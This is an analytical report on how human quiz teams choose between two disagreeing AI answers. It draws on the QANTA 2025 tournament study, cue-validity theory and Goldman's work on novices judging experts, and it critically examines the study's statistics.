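# How human teams choose between conflicting AI answers

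## The choice between two AI answers and how to measure it

People increasingly put the same question to more than one AI system. Commercial workspaces now send a prompt to several language models and show the replies side by side, and *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) counts more than 120,000 such models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When the replies differ, the user must pick one or reject them all, often with no quick way to check them. Few experiments have studied this choice, because most research on AI advice has given people a single AI adviser. The underlying problem is older than AI, however. Psychologists have long studied how people draw conclusions from unreliable signs, and philosophers have asked how a layperson should choose between experts who contradict each other.

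*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a 2025 quiz tournament, in which a team of experienced trivia players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players first said nitrogen. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, which they knew only by nickname. RodeRunner answered carbon with 93% confidence, and Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen was correct, since boron is element 5, fluorine is element 9, and the midpoint is 7. RodeRunner's explanation used the right method but got the sum wrong. The team kept its answer and scored ten points.

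A conflict case is a question on which two AI systems give different answers. A cue is a piece of information that a person uses to decide which answer to pick. The players in this case had five cues: their own knowledge of chemistry (domain knowledge), the text each AI gave in support of its answer (explanation), the two percentages (stated confidence), their beliefs about each system's general reliability (reputation), and the match between Magicarp's answer and their own (agreement). The cues did not all favour the same answer. A team that went by stated confidence would have chosen carbon and lost the points.

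### Popular cues and good cues

Cue use is how often people let a cue decide their choice. It can differ from cue validity, which is how often following the cue leads to the right answer, counting only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right.

The separation comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes his model, in which cues sit like a lens between a fact that nobody can observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, and a person's judgment of it. The strength of a cue's link to the fact is its "ecological validity", and the strength of its link to the judgment is its "utilization". Kenneth Hammond measured both in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond correlated those features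 with the estimates and with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median clinician's estimates correlated 0.47 with the scores. A judge can rely heavily on a cue that is only weakly related to the truth, or overlook one that is strongly related to it. Cues also correlate with one another, which makes it harder to show that a single cue decided a choice. For example, an AI that states high confidence may also write the better explanation.

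For a choice between two options, a plain count is easier to read than a correlation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, took the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which of any two was larger. When only one city had a soccer team in the top league, that city was larger 87% of the time, a percentage known as the cue's validity. When one city was the national capital, it was always larger. But the capital cue separates only 2% of all pairs, compared with 30% for the soccer cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this share the discrimination rate. Someone who used only the capital cue and guessed on every other pair would be right about 51% of the time, compared with about 61% for the soccer cue. Whether a city has a university is a cue with a validity of only 71%, but it separates half of all pairs, so using it alone would also give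 about 61%.

A cue's discrimination rate is the share of questions on which it distinguishes the two AI answers, whereas cue use is people's habit of relying on it. Stated confidence distinguishes the answers whenever the percentages differ, which is nearly always, but people may still ignore it. Reputation can't distinguish them when people know neither system.

### Three decisions that go by the name of reliance

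Delegation means letting an AI act without seeing its output first, while adoption means looking at its answer and then accepting or rejecting it. Gor and colleagues measured both with the same players. Their tournament allowed adoption without delegation, since a team could bar an AI teammate from answering on its own and still read its suggestions on questions where the humans made the final decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly measures whose answers people prefer separately from how much control they hand over. Its participants watched three AI advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas and chose the one they would rather ask. For new tasks, they then decided whether to ask any of the three for advice, whether to let one write a message that they would check first, and whether to let one act in their place.

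Discernment is the skill of picking the right AI answer when AIs disagree. It differs from knowing when to defer to an AI, because a person may know exactly when to defer and still defer to the wrong one. Someone who completely trusts AI can accept every answer from a single adviser, but when two AIs disagree, they still have to choose between the answers. A study with one adviser therefore cannot measure discernment.

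### Answer, advice, second answer

Most experiments follow a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. In the version that Tsuchiya and Baba ran with 348 online crowd workers, each participant read a short profile of a person, made a prediction such as whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. If there were several AI advisers, their advice appeared one after another. Finally, the participant made a second prediction and confidence rating. Every adviser was right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases, so participants had no reason to prefer one over another for its overall accuracy.

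Asking people to answer before and after they see the AI's advice shows what the advice changed. Someone whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed it or may have thought the same all along. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use the first answer to tell these cases apart. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate toward the AI's, from zero for no movement to one for full adoption. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and found this two-step sequence in 20 of them. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, so findings about experts come from few studies. The sequence differs from ordinary use, where people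 often read an AI's answer before forming their own, and a person who has just committed to an answer may be slower to leave it.

When the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right, four things can happen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists them in these terms, except that it calls the last one "incorrect self-reliance":

| First answer | AI's answer | The person | Outcome |
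|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | switches to the AI's | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | switches to the AI's | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance is giving up a right answer for a wrong one that an AI proposed, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer although an AI offered the right one. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that define over-reliance this way and ten that define it more broadly, to include anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer, whatever they thought at first. Under the broader definition, mistakes that people would have made alone are attributed to the AI's influence. Rates from the two groups of studies are not comparable.

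Measures of under-reliance and over-reliance don't fit a choice between two AI advisers very well. Gor and colleagues count under-reliance when a team starts out wrong, at least one AI gives the right answer, and the team does not switch. They count over-reliance when a team starts out right, at least one AI is wrong, and the team switches. If a team starts out wrong and switches to the wrong one of two AI suggestions, by these definitions it did not under-rely, because it switched, or over-rely, because it had no right answer to give up. The mistake is purely one of discernment, and teams can make it often even when their rates of over- and under-reliance are low.

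*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to catch this kind of error. It starts from a contradiction in results with a single AI. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, but most of the errors counted in several such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much. The paper defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and compares this with the level of an ideal judge who has the same information. Part of any shortfall in performance compared with the ideal judge comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

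The same split applies to two AIs. Suppose that, in the cases where exactly one AI is right, each is right half the time. A person who flips a coin follows each AI half the time, as would a judge who always chose correctly. The coin-flipper therefore relies on each AI the right amount, and the entire loss is discrimination loss.

### What a cue is worth

How much can a good cue add? If people always end up with one of the two AI answers, their accuracy is

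share of questions both AIs get right + (share exactly one gets right × cue validity).

If two AIs are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and exactly one is right on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Both are wrong on the remaining 16%, where the humans can be right only by giving a different answer of their own.

A coin flip picks the right answer in half of the 48% of cases where only one AI is right. Adding the 36% where both are right gives a total accuracy of 60%, no better than using one AI and ignoring the other. A cue that is right 75% of the time raises the total to 72% (36 + 36), and a perfect cue raises it to 84%, the maximum. A cue that is right only 40% of the time gives about 55%, which is worse than flipping a coin.

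Coverage matters here as it did for the German cities. A perfect cue available in only a tenth of the 48%, with guessing in the rest, raises accuracy from 60% to a little over 62%. A mediocre cue with 70% validity that is always available raises it to nearly 70%.

When two AIs disagree on an open question, both can be wrong, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question. In the example above, if the two AIs never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 64% of questions, and in a quarter of those disagreements neither is right. Validity as defined here excludes these cases, so a cue's validity will be higher than the success rate of people who follow it in every disagreement.

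Sometimes people know nothing about the question but do know how good each AI is. Let the first AI be right with probability p and the second with probability q, with independent errors. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is p(1−q). The chance of the reverse is q(1−p). So if exactly one is right, the probability that it is the first is

p(1−q) / [p(1−q) + q(1−p)].

With p at 80% and q at 60%, the formula gives 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. With equal accuracies it gives 50%, and neither model has a better track record to follow. The formula assumes independent errors, which is wrong for models that tend to miss the same questions.

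Both AIs are right on 48% of questions, and exactly one is right on 44%. Always following the better AI gives the right answer on 73% of the latter, which adds 32 points for a total of 80%. This total necessarily equals the better AI's own accuracy, since the rule never departs from its answers. A perfect cue would reach 92%. To gain any of the remaining 12 points, people need a cue that changes from question to question and sometimes favours the weaker AI.

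Stated confidence is meant to be such a cue, but its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If RodeRunner's 93% and Magicarp's 87% had both been calibrated, and their errors independent, the formula would have given carbon odds of about two to one. If one system's 93% means the same as another's 70%, comparing the stated numbers can favor the answer that is less likely to be right.

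### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) posed the general problem in *Experts*, with human experts rather than machines. A novice hears two experts make incompatible claims. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none solid enough to judge the experts by, and will not become an expert before having to decide. Goldman thought the novice could still sometimes be justified in trusting one expert more, and he listed five sources of evidence the novice could use.

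The first kind of evidence is the experts' own arguments, which correspond to the explanations that AIs attach to their answers. Goldman is cautious about these arguments because a novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But a novice can notice when one expert rebuts every point the rival makes and the rival rebuts none. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise.

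Agreement from other experts, the agreement cue, is next on Goldman's list. He denies that more experts agreeing always means more evidence. If one expert's belief in a claim already counts as evidence, a second expert's belief adds to it only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever the guru says is equally likely to agree in both cases, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that this principle is true in general, arguing that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

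Two more of Goldman's sources of evidence make up what people call reputation. One is appraisal by third parties, including credentials; the nearest equivalent for AI would be a published ranking of models. The other is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. To use it, a novice must know which past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is sometimes possible without expertise, because a question can be too hard for a layperson at one time and easy later. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. People who are shown the correct answer after each quiz question can likewise check past answers without expertise. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally have such records.

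His remaining source, the experts' interests and biases, has no close counterpart among the cues in the nitrogen case, where neither AI had an evident stake in the answer. Such interests can matter a great deal among human experts. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

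Goldman's list omits two of the cues, domain knowledge and stated confidence. He excludes domain knowledge by definition, because a person who can judge the claims directly is no longer a novice. The trivia players were somewhere between novices and experts, knowing a lot about some questions and little about others. The closest cue to stated confidence that Goldman discusses is how quickly and smoothly an expert answers a rival. He distrusts it because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

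## The quiz tournament that recorded which cue decided

The team that kept nitrogen was playing in QANTA 2025, a competition held by University of Maryland researchers who had spent more than a decade building AI systems to beat people at quizzes. In 2025 they put humans and AIs on the same side, a change described in Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*. They also filmed the games, and Gor and colleagues used the recordings to note what each team relied on when it changed its answer. Most experiments on AI advice record whether people accept it but not why.

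### Players, questions and AI teammates

The competition had an in-person part on June 14 and an online part on June 21. Twenty-three people took part, in nine teams of up to three. They averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, with a range from one year to more than seven, and several had appeared on national game shows. They played mainly for fun, though the top three teams in each part won between $50 and $150. In-person and online teams did not differ significantly in their accuracy on bonus questions or in how often they changed their answers, so Gor and colleagues analysed them together.

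QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* lists one winner who shares a name with a co-author of the paper, and two who share names with people thanked in the paper for writing questions. The three were on different teams, so a third of the teams may have had a member with ties to the project.

In each of the 24 games, two teams play 20 turns. A turn opens with a tossup, a question that a moderator reads aloud and that any player, human or AI, may interrupt to answer. A right answer earns ten points and gives that team alone a three-part bonus question, with each part worth another ten. The humans decide the team's bonus answers, and all the evidence on cues comes from the bonuses. Wrong bonus answers lose no points, so a team with no idea has no reason to leave a blank when it could give an AI's answer. Teams that win more tossups also answer more bonuses, so the stronger teams supplied more of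 the data.

Question writers tried to make the bonuses hard for both people and AIs. People struggle with precise facts and with links between distant subjects, while AI systems do worse on indirect references and on reasoning that depends on culture. Gor and colleagues sorted the questions by comparing average human and AI accuracy. About 45% were harder for humans by more than 20 percentage points, and 11% were harder for AIs by the same margin. Another 18% were hard for both, with accuracy below 40% on each side, and the remaining 26% were balanced. Players therefore needed help on many questions, and the AI help was wrong on a good number.

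The AI teammates came from an open competition that ran for four weeks before the tournament. Builders entered about 25 systems for the bonus questions, and the organisers tested them on 80 separate questions and chose from the best, aiming for variety. QANTA warned builders in its call for entries that a model with 75% accuracy that was convincingly wrong the rest of the time would do worse than one with 66% accuracy that answered "I don't know" when appropriate. This gave builders a reason to make stated confidence informative.

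The paper reports 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its appendix lists eight systems, each with one component for tossups and another for bonuses, which may explain the figure of 16. Five of the eight bonus components call a single model once. The other three work in three or four steps, with separate steps to propose an answer, check it or set the confidence. Six of the eight systems use at least one OpenAI model. All these models are much weaker than today's, so the accuracies below are weak evidence about current AI.

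### One question from first guess to final answer

On each part of a bonus, the players first confer and give a shared answer without help. This answer does not score, and nobody tells them whether it is right. They then see the answers of their two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. After discussing them, they can keep their own answer, adopt an AI's or give a new one, and this final answer scores.

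On the third part of bonus 13 in round four of the online tournament, a team gave its first answer and then saw that one AI teammate, Magicarp, had given the same answer with 95% confidence. The other, which the paper calls System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence. Agreement and stated confidence both favoured the team's first answer. But the players read the explanations, and one said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because it drew on the text of the question. The team switched to System 1's answer, which was correct.

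One of the paper's authors, who had experience of trivia tournaments, watched the videos and recorded which cue decided each choice, based on what the players cited as they talked. The cues were agreement between the AIs, the players' own knowledge, an explanation, a confidence score and a system's reputation. On the thirteenth bonus, the spoken remark makes the cue fairly clear. Where players gave no discernible reason, Gor and colleagues call the selection random.

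### What two AI teammates added

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| A perfect pick between its two AIs | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The two middle rows show how much depended on the choice between the AIs. A perfect pick scores 18.2 points higher than a random one. When exactly one AI is right, a random pick misses half the time and a perfect pick never does, so the share of questions with exactly one right AI is twice that gap, or 36.4%. Both AIs were right on 41.2% of questions, and neither was on 22.4%.

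If the AIs' errors had been independent, two systems with 59.4% accuracy would both have failed on about 16% of questions. Both failed more often than that, as expected of systems built on related models and facing questions aimed at common AI weaknesses. Shared failures reduce what a team can gain by choosing well between the two.

The final answers were nevertheless 4.1 points more accurate than a perfect pick between the AIs, so on at least 4.1% of questions the team must have been right when both AIs were wrong. In most of these cases the players could have had the answer from the start, since either the team's first answer or one of the AIs' answers was right on 81.2% of questions. The final accuracy was half a point higher than this 81.2%. Teams could put together a new answer, sometimes from an AI's explanation, which may mention the right answer even when the AI's guess is wrong.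 But the half point could also come from a difference in marking, because human judges validated the teams' answers while an automatic tool marked the AIs'.

Most of the rise from 42.8% to 81.7% must come from the AIs' answers. A second round of discussion may also have helped a little, but the exact split is unknown because no team got a second try without AI.

Gor and colleagues also report that when players did not know the answer themselves, they picked the right AI 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The paper's cue table shows what the players based their choices on.

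### The record of what decided each choice

The table covers 682 decisions in which the team changed its first answer and at least one available answer, the team's own or an AI's, was right. In each, the team had a real choice, because the AIs either disagreed or agreed on something other than the team's answer. The paper gives only percentages, but they convert into whole numbers of decisions. The last column adds 95% intervals, the range of underlying success rates that fit the count reasonably well, calculated with Wilson's method because it suits small samples.

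| What decided the choice | Decisions | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the two AIs | 375 | 375 | 100% | 99–100% |
| Domain knowledge | 231 | 210 | 91% | 87–94% |
| Explanation | 30 | 25 | 83% | 66–93% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 11 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Reputation | 13 | 9 | 69% | 42–87% |
| Stated confidence | 11 | 6 | 55% | 28–79% |

In the 375 agreement decisions, both AIs gave the same answer and the team replaced its own answer with theirs. The teams chose between conflicting AIs in the other 307 decisions and got 261 (85%) of them right.

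Teams relied on domain knowledge in three quarters of those 307 decisions. They rarely relied on the cues that require no knowledge of the subject, which are the ones a layperson would have to use: explanations in 30 decisions, reputation in 13 and stated confidence in 11. In the 76 decisions that didn't rest on domain knowledge, teams were right 51 times, or 67%. Explanations account for most of the advantage over a coin flip, since teams were right in only 26 of the 46 decisions in the other three rows.

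These figures come from the appendix of the preprint that Gor and colleagues posted in May 2026. The preprint's main text and the version published in *Findings of the ACL* in July instead give 52.3% for stated confidence and 92.4% for domain knowledge. The published version also gives 85.7% for explanations and slightly lower overall accuracies (42.6%, 59.2%, 77.5% and 81.4%). In its appendix, the text gives 81% for domain knowledge but the table beside it gives 92.4%, and some headings still contain the word "placeholder".

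The appendix table in the preprint is the better source because its percentages correspond to possible counts. The passage that gives 52.3% for stated confidence also gives 2.2% as the share of choices it decided, which would be 15 out of 682. No sample smaller than 44 can produce 52.3%.

### Which differences survive

Choosing by domain knowledge did better than choosing by stated confidence (210 of 231 versus 6 of 11). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Domain knowledge also did clearly better than choosing on no apparent basis.

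The rest of the order is not secure. Domain knowledge leads explanations by eight points, but with only 30 decisions in the explanation row, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Explanations lead stated confidence by 29 points, but even that gap would arise by chance about one time in ten. Two other comparisons look more reliable: domain knowledge against reputation (about one in 30) and explanations against no clear basis (about one in 65). But the five rows allow ten comparisons, so one or two results like these would not be surprising by chance alone.

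The bottom three rows cannot be ranked. Stated confidence was the deciding cue in only 11 decisions, so one more correct decision would have raised its accuracy to 64%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 45%. Gor and colleagues conclude that stated confidence picks the right answer at a rate near chance, and they recommend that developers put the scores of different systems on a common scale. The recommendation may well be sound, but 11 decisions are weak evidence for the finding, because they fit a cue that is right 75% of the time about as well as one that is right 35% of the time.

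Even these intervals are too narrow. Wilson's method treats every decision as independent, but these came from nine teams, which often made three consecutive decisions on the same theme with the same two AIs. One team that tended to rely on confidence scores, or one AI that gave inflated ones, could account for much of a row with 11 entries. More data may come from a second tournament, this time with pictures as well as text, which TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* announced for June 27 and 28, 2026.

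The counts are better evidence of which cues teams used than of how valid those cues were. When agreement among the AIs did not settle the choice, teams most often relied on domain knowledge, which was the basis for 231 decisions, compared with 30 for the next most common cue. Teams also cited explanations nearly three times as often as stated confidence.

### Why the shares are not yet cue validities

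A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer across all questions on which exactly one of two answers is right. The table shows only how often teams were right when they chose to follow the cue. No experimenter assigned cues to questions, and players had good reasons to use different cues on different questions.

This may affect stated confidence most. A team will probably use what it knows about a subject and look at the confidence scores only when it knows nothing. Those questions are likely to be obscure, so the AIs may be guessing too. Suppose there are 200 conflict cases with exactly one right answer. On 150 of them the players know enough to judge, and the more confident AI is right 70% of the time. On the other 50 they know nothing, and the more confident AI is right half the time. Over all 200 cases the cue has a validity of 65%, but if the team uses it only on the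 50 hard ones, its recorded validity will be 50%.

The same selection makes domain knowledge look more reliable than it is. Players cite their own knowledge when they have some, so the 91% figure describes questions they knew about, and doesn't predict how they would do if they had to rely on their knowledge for every question. A fair comparison would apply each cue to the same set of conflict cases, whatever the team did. For stated confidence, this only requires counting how often the AI with the higher score was right. Gor and colleagues have released their dataset, which includes the confidence scores and whether each answer was correct.

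The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show causes. For example, an AI with high confidence may be answering easier questions, and a player who says an explanation is convincing may have been swayed by the confidence score next to it.

One person coded the cues, and the paper reports no check on that coding, although two judges checked whether answers were correct and agreed more than 95% of the time. The paper also does not report that the coder was unaware of the outcomes. This matters particularly for domain knowledge, which the published version describes as "identifying correct guesses from their own expertise". A coder who knows the outcome may be more likely to conclude that the players recognised the answer when their choice was right, and to call the choice random when it was wrong. A few such judgments would barely change the results for domain knowledge, which has 231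 decisions, but they could change the rows with fewer decisions a lot.

#### The decisions outside the table

Agreement has a perfect score largely because the table includes only cases where at least one available answer was right. If a team starts out wrong and both AIs give the same wrong answer, the table excludes the case. Among the remaining cases, agreement can fail only if a team gives up a right answer for a wrong one that the AIs share. The 100% score means that no team did this, but it does not show that two agreeing AIs are always right.

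QANTA's results page describes a bonus of the kind that the condition excludes. The question was about Bruegel's painting *Peasant Wedding*, and the correct answer was bowls. The players were considering pies, and the AIs suggested loaves of bread and pies. Nobody had the right answer, so the team would have been wrong whichever cue it followed. No available answer was right on 18.8% of all questions, which gives an idea of how many the condition excludes.

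Following AI looks less reliable in another of the paper's figures, which doesn't apply this condition. On about half the questions, teams had no first answer or were not confident in it. They adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of those cases, and the AI was right in 73.4%. By comparison, teams were right in 93% of the 682 decisions in the cue table.

The table also leaves out every case in which a team kept its first answer. It therefore omits the nitrogen question, where the players faced two conflicting AIs and chose well, and the cases in which a team kept a wrong answer while an AI had the right one. These omissions could bias the figure for domain knowledge in either direction, since players who trust their own knowledge will sometimes keep a right answer and sometimes a wrong one.

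A rough check suggests that the effect is small. According to the paper's breakdown of reliance errors, teams facing two AIs that disagreed kept a right answer about 234 times, and kept a wrong one about 36 times when an AI had offered the right one. If all these choices had rested on domain knowledge, choices based on that cue would have been right 444 times out of 501, or 89% instead of 91%. Some surely rested on other cues, such as one AI's agreement with the team.

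#### What counts as chance

When a team chooses between two answers and exactly one is right, a random pick succeeds half the time. If the team's own first answer differs from both AI answers, and only one of the three is right, a random pick succeeds a third of the time. A team that has already dropped a right answer can only do worse, because any AI answer that differs from it is wrong. The right benchmark for the table is somewhat below 50% and varies from question to question. The interval for stated confidence, 28% to 79%, includes both a third and a half, so we can't tell from the data whether the cue beat chance by either standard.

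### Reliance errors and a total that does not add up

Teams rarely relied on AI too little or too much. They under-relied on it in about 39 of 998 opportunities (3.9%) and over-relied on it in about 11 of 666 (1.7%).

The low rates partly reflect easy cases. In 421 of the 666 cases where the team started out right, the two AIs agreed with each other, usually on the team's own answer, which gave the team no reason to change it. When the AIs disagreed, the rates were higher, at 6.2% for under-reliance and 4.5% for over-reliance. These rates are more relevant to choosing between conflicting answers, and the difference between them is small.

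The researchers had expected players to rely too much on AI, according to Maryland Today, but the stronger players often trusted their own knowledge when an AI disagreed, and in many cases they were right. A later article, *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), by contrast, reports that people in the study were underconfident, and that the worst case was a team that had the answer but deferred to the AI. The paper did record such cases, but it recorded more than three times as many of the opposite mistake.

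The counts may miss some cases in which teams gave way to the AIs. Gor and colleagues record a team as starting out wrong if its first submitted answer is wrong, even if one player had the right answer. QANTA's results page describes a bonus on which the answer was Luxembourg City and the AIs suggested Bonn and Brussels. Teams that had discussed Luxembourg switched to the AIs' suggestions. Unless they had formally submitted Luxembourg as their first answer, this would not count as over-reliance, nor would it appear in the cue table, because no submitted answer was right.

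A more basic problem is that the 998 and 666 opportunities add up to 1,664, but the tournament reportedly produced only 1,440 bonus decisions. No decision should be in both groups, since a team cannot start out both right and wrong. The 998 is too large even by itself. If 42.8% of first answers were right, only about 824 of 1,440 were wrong, and an AI had the right answer in only some of those cases.

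The figure of 1,440 bonus decisions is doubtful. It assumes that a team won the tossup in all 20 turns of all 24 games (24 × 20 × 3), but the paper lists only 387 tossup responses. If each response stands for one tossup, there were at most 1,161 bonus decisions. The counts in a chart in the published version sum to 1,155, which would fit. But the same chart implies an under-reliance rate of 7.0%, while the text of that version gives 3.7%. An overview of the dataset also mentions about 450 changed answers, fewer than the 682 in the cue table.

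Neither version of the paper explains these differences. They affect the reliance rates most, because a rate of 3.9% could easily become 7% with another denominator. The cue table is less affected, since its rows add up to its stated totals and each percentage matches a whole number of decisions. However, it is unclear what share of the tournament's decisions the table includes.

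## Domain knowledge

Domain knowledge is what the people on a team already know about the subject of a question. Teams used it to decide three quarters of the tournament's choices between conflicting AIs, and they were right 90.9% of the time when they did. The players may know the answer outright, like the team that said nitrogen before seeing any AI answers. They may not think of the answer but recognise it when an AI gives it. Or they may know just enough to rule out one answer and take the other.

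Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* that ornithologists know about habitats and migration as well as plumage. Someone who cannot name the bird in a photograph may still rule out one of two suggested species because it never visits that coast. Ruling out one answer settles a yes-or-no question, but on an open question the team may then accept another wrong answer.

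Self-confidence is how sure people feel, and they can feel sure without knowing anything. General skill is how much people know on average, which may not help with a particular question. For example, a player who answers 80% of chemistry questions correctly still gets 20% wrong.

### Why knowledge should help

The argument for relying on domain knowledge has three premises. The first is that recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so seeing two AI answers lets people use knowledge they could not have recalled unaided. The second is that people's knowledge is independent of the AIs' errors, so they can use it to catch mistakes that the AIs' output does not reveal. The third is that people can tell when they know something, so they will use their knowledge where it is good and otherwise look for another cue.

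A small model shows how much depends on people's ability to tell. Take the conflict cases in which exactly one AI is right. Suppose the team knows which one in a share k of them, is wrongly convinced in a share f, and flips a coin in the rest. Its chance of picking the right answer is

k + (1 − k − f) / 2 = (1 + k − f) / 2.

A team that knows the answer in 40% of cases and is never wrongly convinced picks correctly 70% of the time. If it is also wrongly convinced in 20% of cases, its success rate drops to 60%, because each case in which the team is wrongly convinced offsets one in which it knows the answer.

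### Recognition and recall

The tournament's cue table leaves out every team that kept its first answer, so it is mostly evidence about how players recognize and rule out answers. In the 231 decisions that rested on domain knowledge, the players had first given a different answer or none, and then used what they knew to judge the answers on the screen.

The 83.3% success rate of players who did not know the answer themselves also supports the premise. If they either recognised the right answer or flipped a coin, the formula above puts k at about two thirds, meaning they recognised the answer in about two out of three cases where they had failed to produce it.

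That estimate is probably too high, because explanations and other cues also helped the players choose. Gor and colleagues report that discernment rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds, with the clearest gains on the hardest questions. The players could not have learned enough trivia in an afternoon to explain that rise. They may have learned which AIs to believe, or the later themes may have suited them better.

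Even specialists do not always recognize the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions, so the right answer was always among the options. Working alone, the physicians chose it 70.8% of the time. People also can't recognize the right answer unless somebody offers it, and on more than a fifth of the tournament's questions, neither AI did.

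### Shared blind spots

In the tournament, questions that were hard for the AIs tended to be hard for people too, although the writers had tried to find questions where one side could make up for the other. At least one of the two AIs was right on 77.6% of questions. Counting the team's first answer as well raises that share by only 3.6 points, to 81.2%, so teams' first answers were right on about 16% of the questions both AIs missed. If human and AI errors were independent, that figure would have been 42.8%, the teams' overall accuracy.

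Teams also knew less when the AIs disagreed, which is when they most needed to choose between the AIs. In the paper's breakdown of reliance errors, teams' first answer was right in 421 of 838 cases (50%) where the two AIs agreed, but in only 245 of 826 (30%) where they disagreed. These counts add up to more decisions than the tournament reportedly produced, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the gap is wide.

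Their knowledge still helps when AI answers conflict. A team that gets 30% of these questions right before seeing any AI answers can also recognize some correct answers it didn't come up with itself. But a team's usual accuracy on a subject overstates how often its knowledge will settle a disagreement.

### Whether teams could tell when they knew

Gor and colleagues split the reliance errors by whether the team was confident in its first answer. The table shows their percentages as counts, which have the same uncertain totals.

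| | Team confident | Team unsure |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, AIs agreed | 398 of 462 (86%) | 23 of 376 (6%) |
| First answer right, AIs disagreed | 234 of 348 (67%) | 11 of 478 (2%) |
| Kept a wrong answer when help was available | 30 of 178 (16.9%) | 9 of 820 (1.1%) |
| Gave up a right answer | 8 of 632 (1.3%) | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |

Confident teams were usually right, and unsure teams almost never were. This contrast is partly trivial, since the unsure group seems to include teams that had no answer and so could not be right. Comparing confident teams with each other is more useful. They were right 86% of the time when the AIs agreed and 67% when they disagreed, so confidence was a weaker sign of knowledge when teams had to choose between conflicting answers.

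Confident teams made most of the mistakes that come from ignoring good advice. They kept a wrong answer in 16.9% of the cases where an AI could have helped, and in 24.6% when the two AIs disagreed. Unsure teams did so in 1.1%. Even so, confident teams that were wrong changed their answer about five times out of six, and seeing a better answer was often enough to persuade them.

Unsure teams had the opposite problem. They were more likely than confident teams to give up a right answer, but they rarely had one. The 8.8% figure is based on three cases.

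#### Strong teams were not the best users of AI

Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using AI. Teams in the middle of the quiz skill range had the best balance between over- and under-reliance. Some strong teams, such as Team 8, relied on the AIs too little, and weak ones, such as Team 4, too much. A plausible reason for the under-reliance is that strong players are confident more often, and so are more likely to be confident when they are wrong.

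With only nine teams, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant, so a real link between the two skills could easily go undetected. An appendix also reports that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill players, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22%. Both findings could be true, since players may judge their own knowledge well on average and still hold on too long to the few wrong answers they feel sure of.

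### Experts, novices and imperfect advice

Earlier findings on how expertise affects reliance on AI are mixed. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) review earlier research in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* and report that people who do better on their own also tend to do better with AI. They cite a study of child welfare offices in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones did more screening of their own. Morrison and colleagues describe an online chess experiment in which expertise lowered trust in the AI, and a manufacturing study in which more expert practitioners accepted the AI's explanations more readily. In Morrison and colleagues' own experiment, 136 people identified birds, first alone and then with AI advice, and expertise affected both how they relied on the AI and how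 well they did with it.

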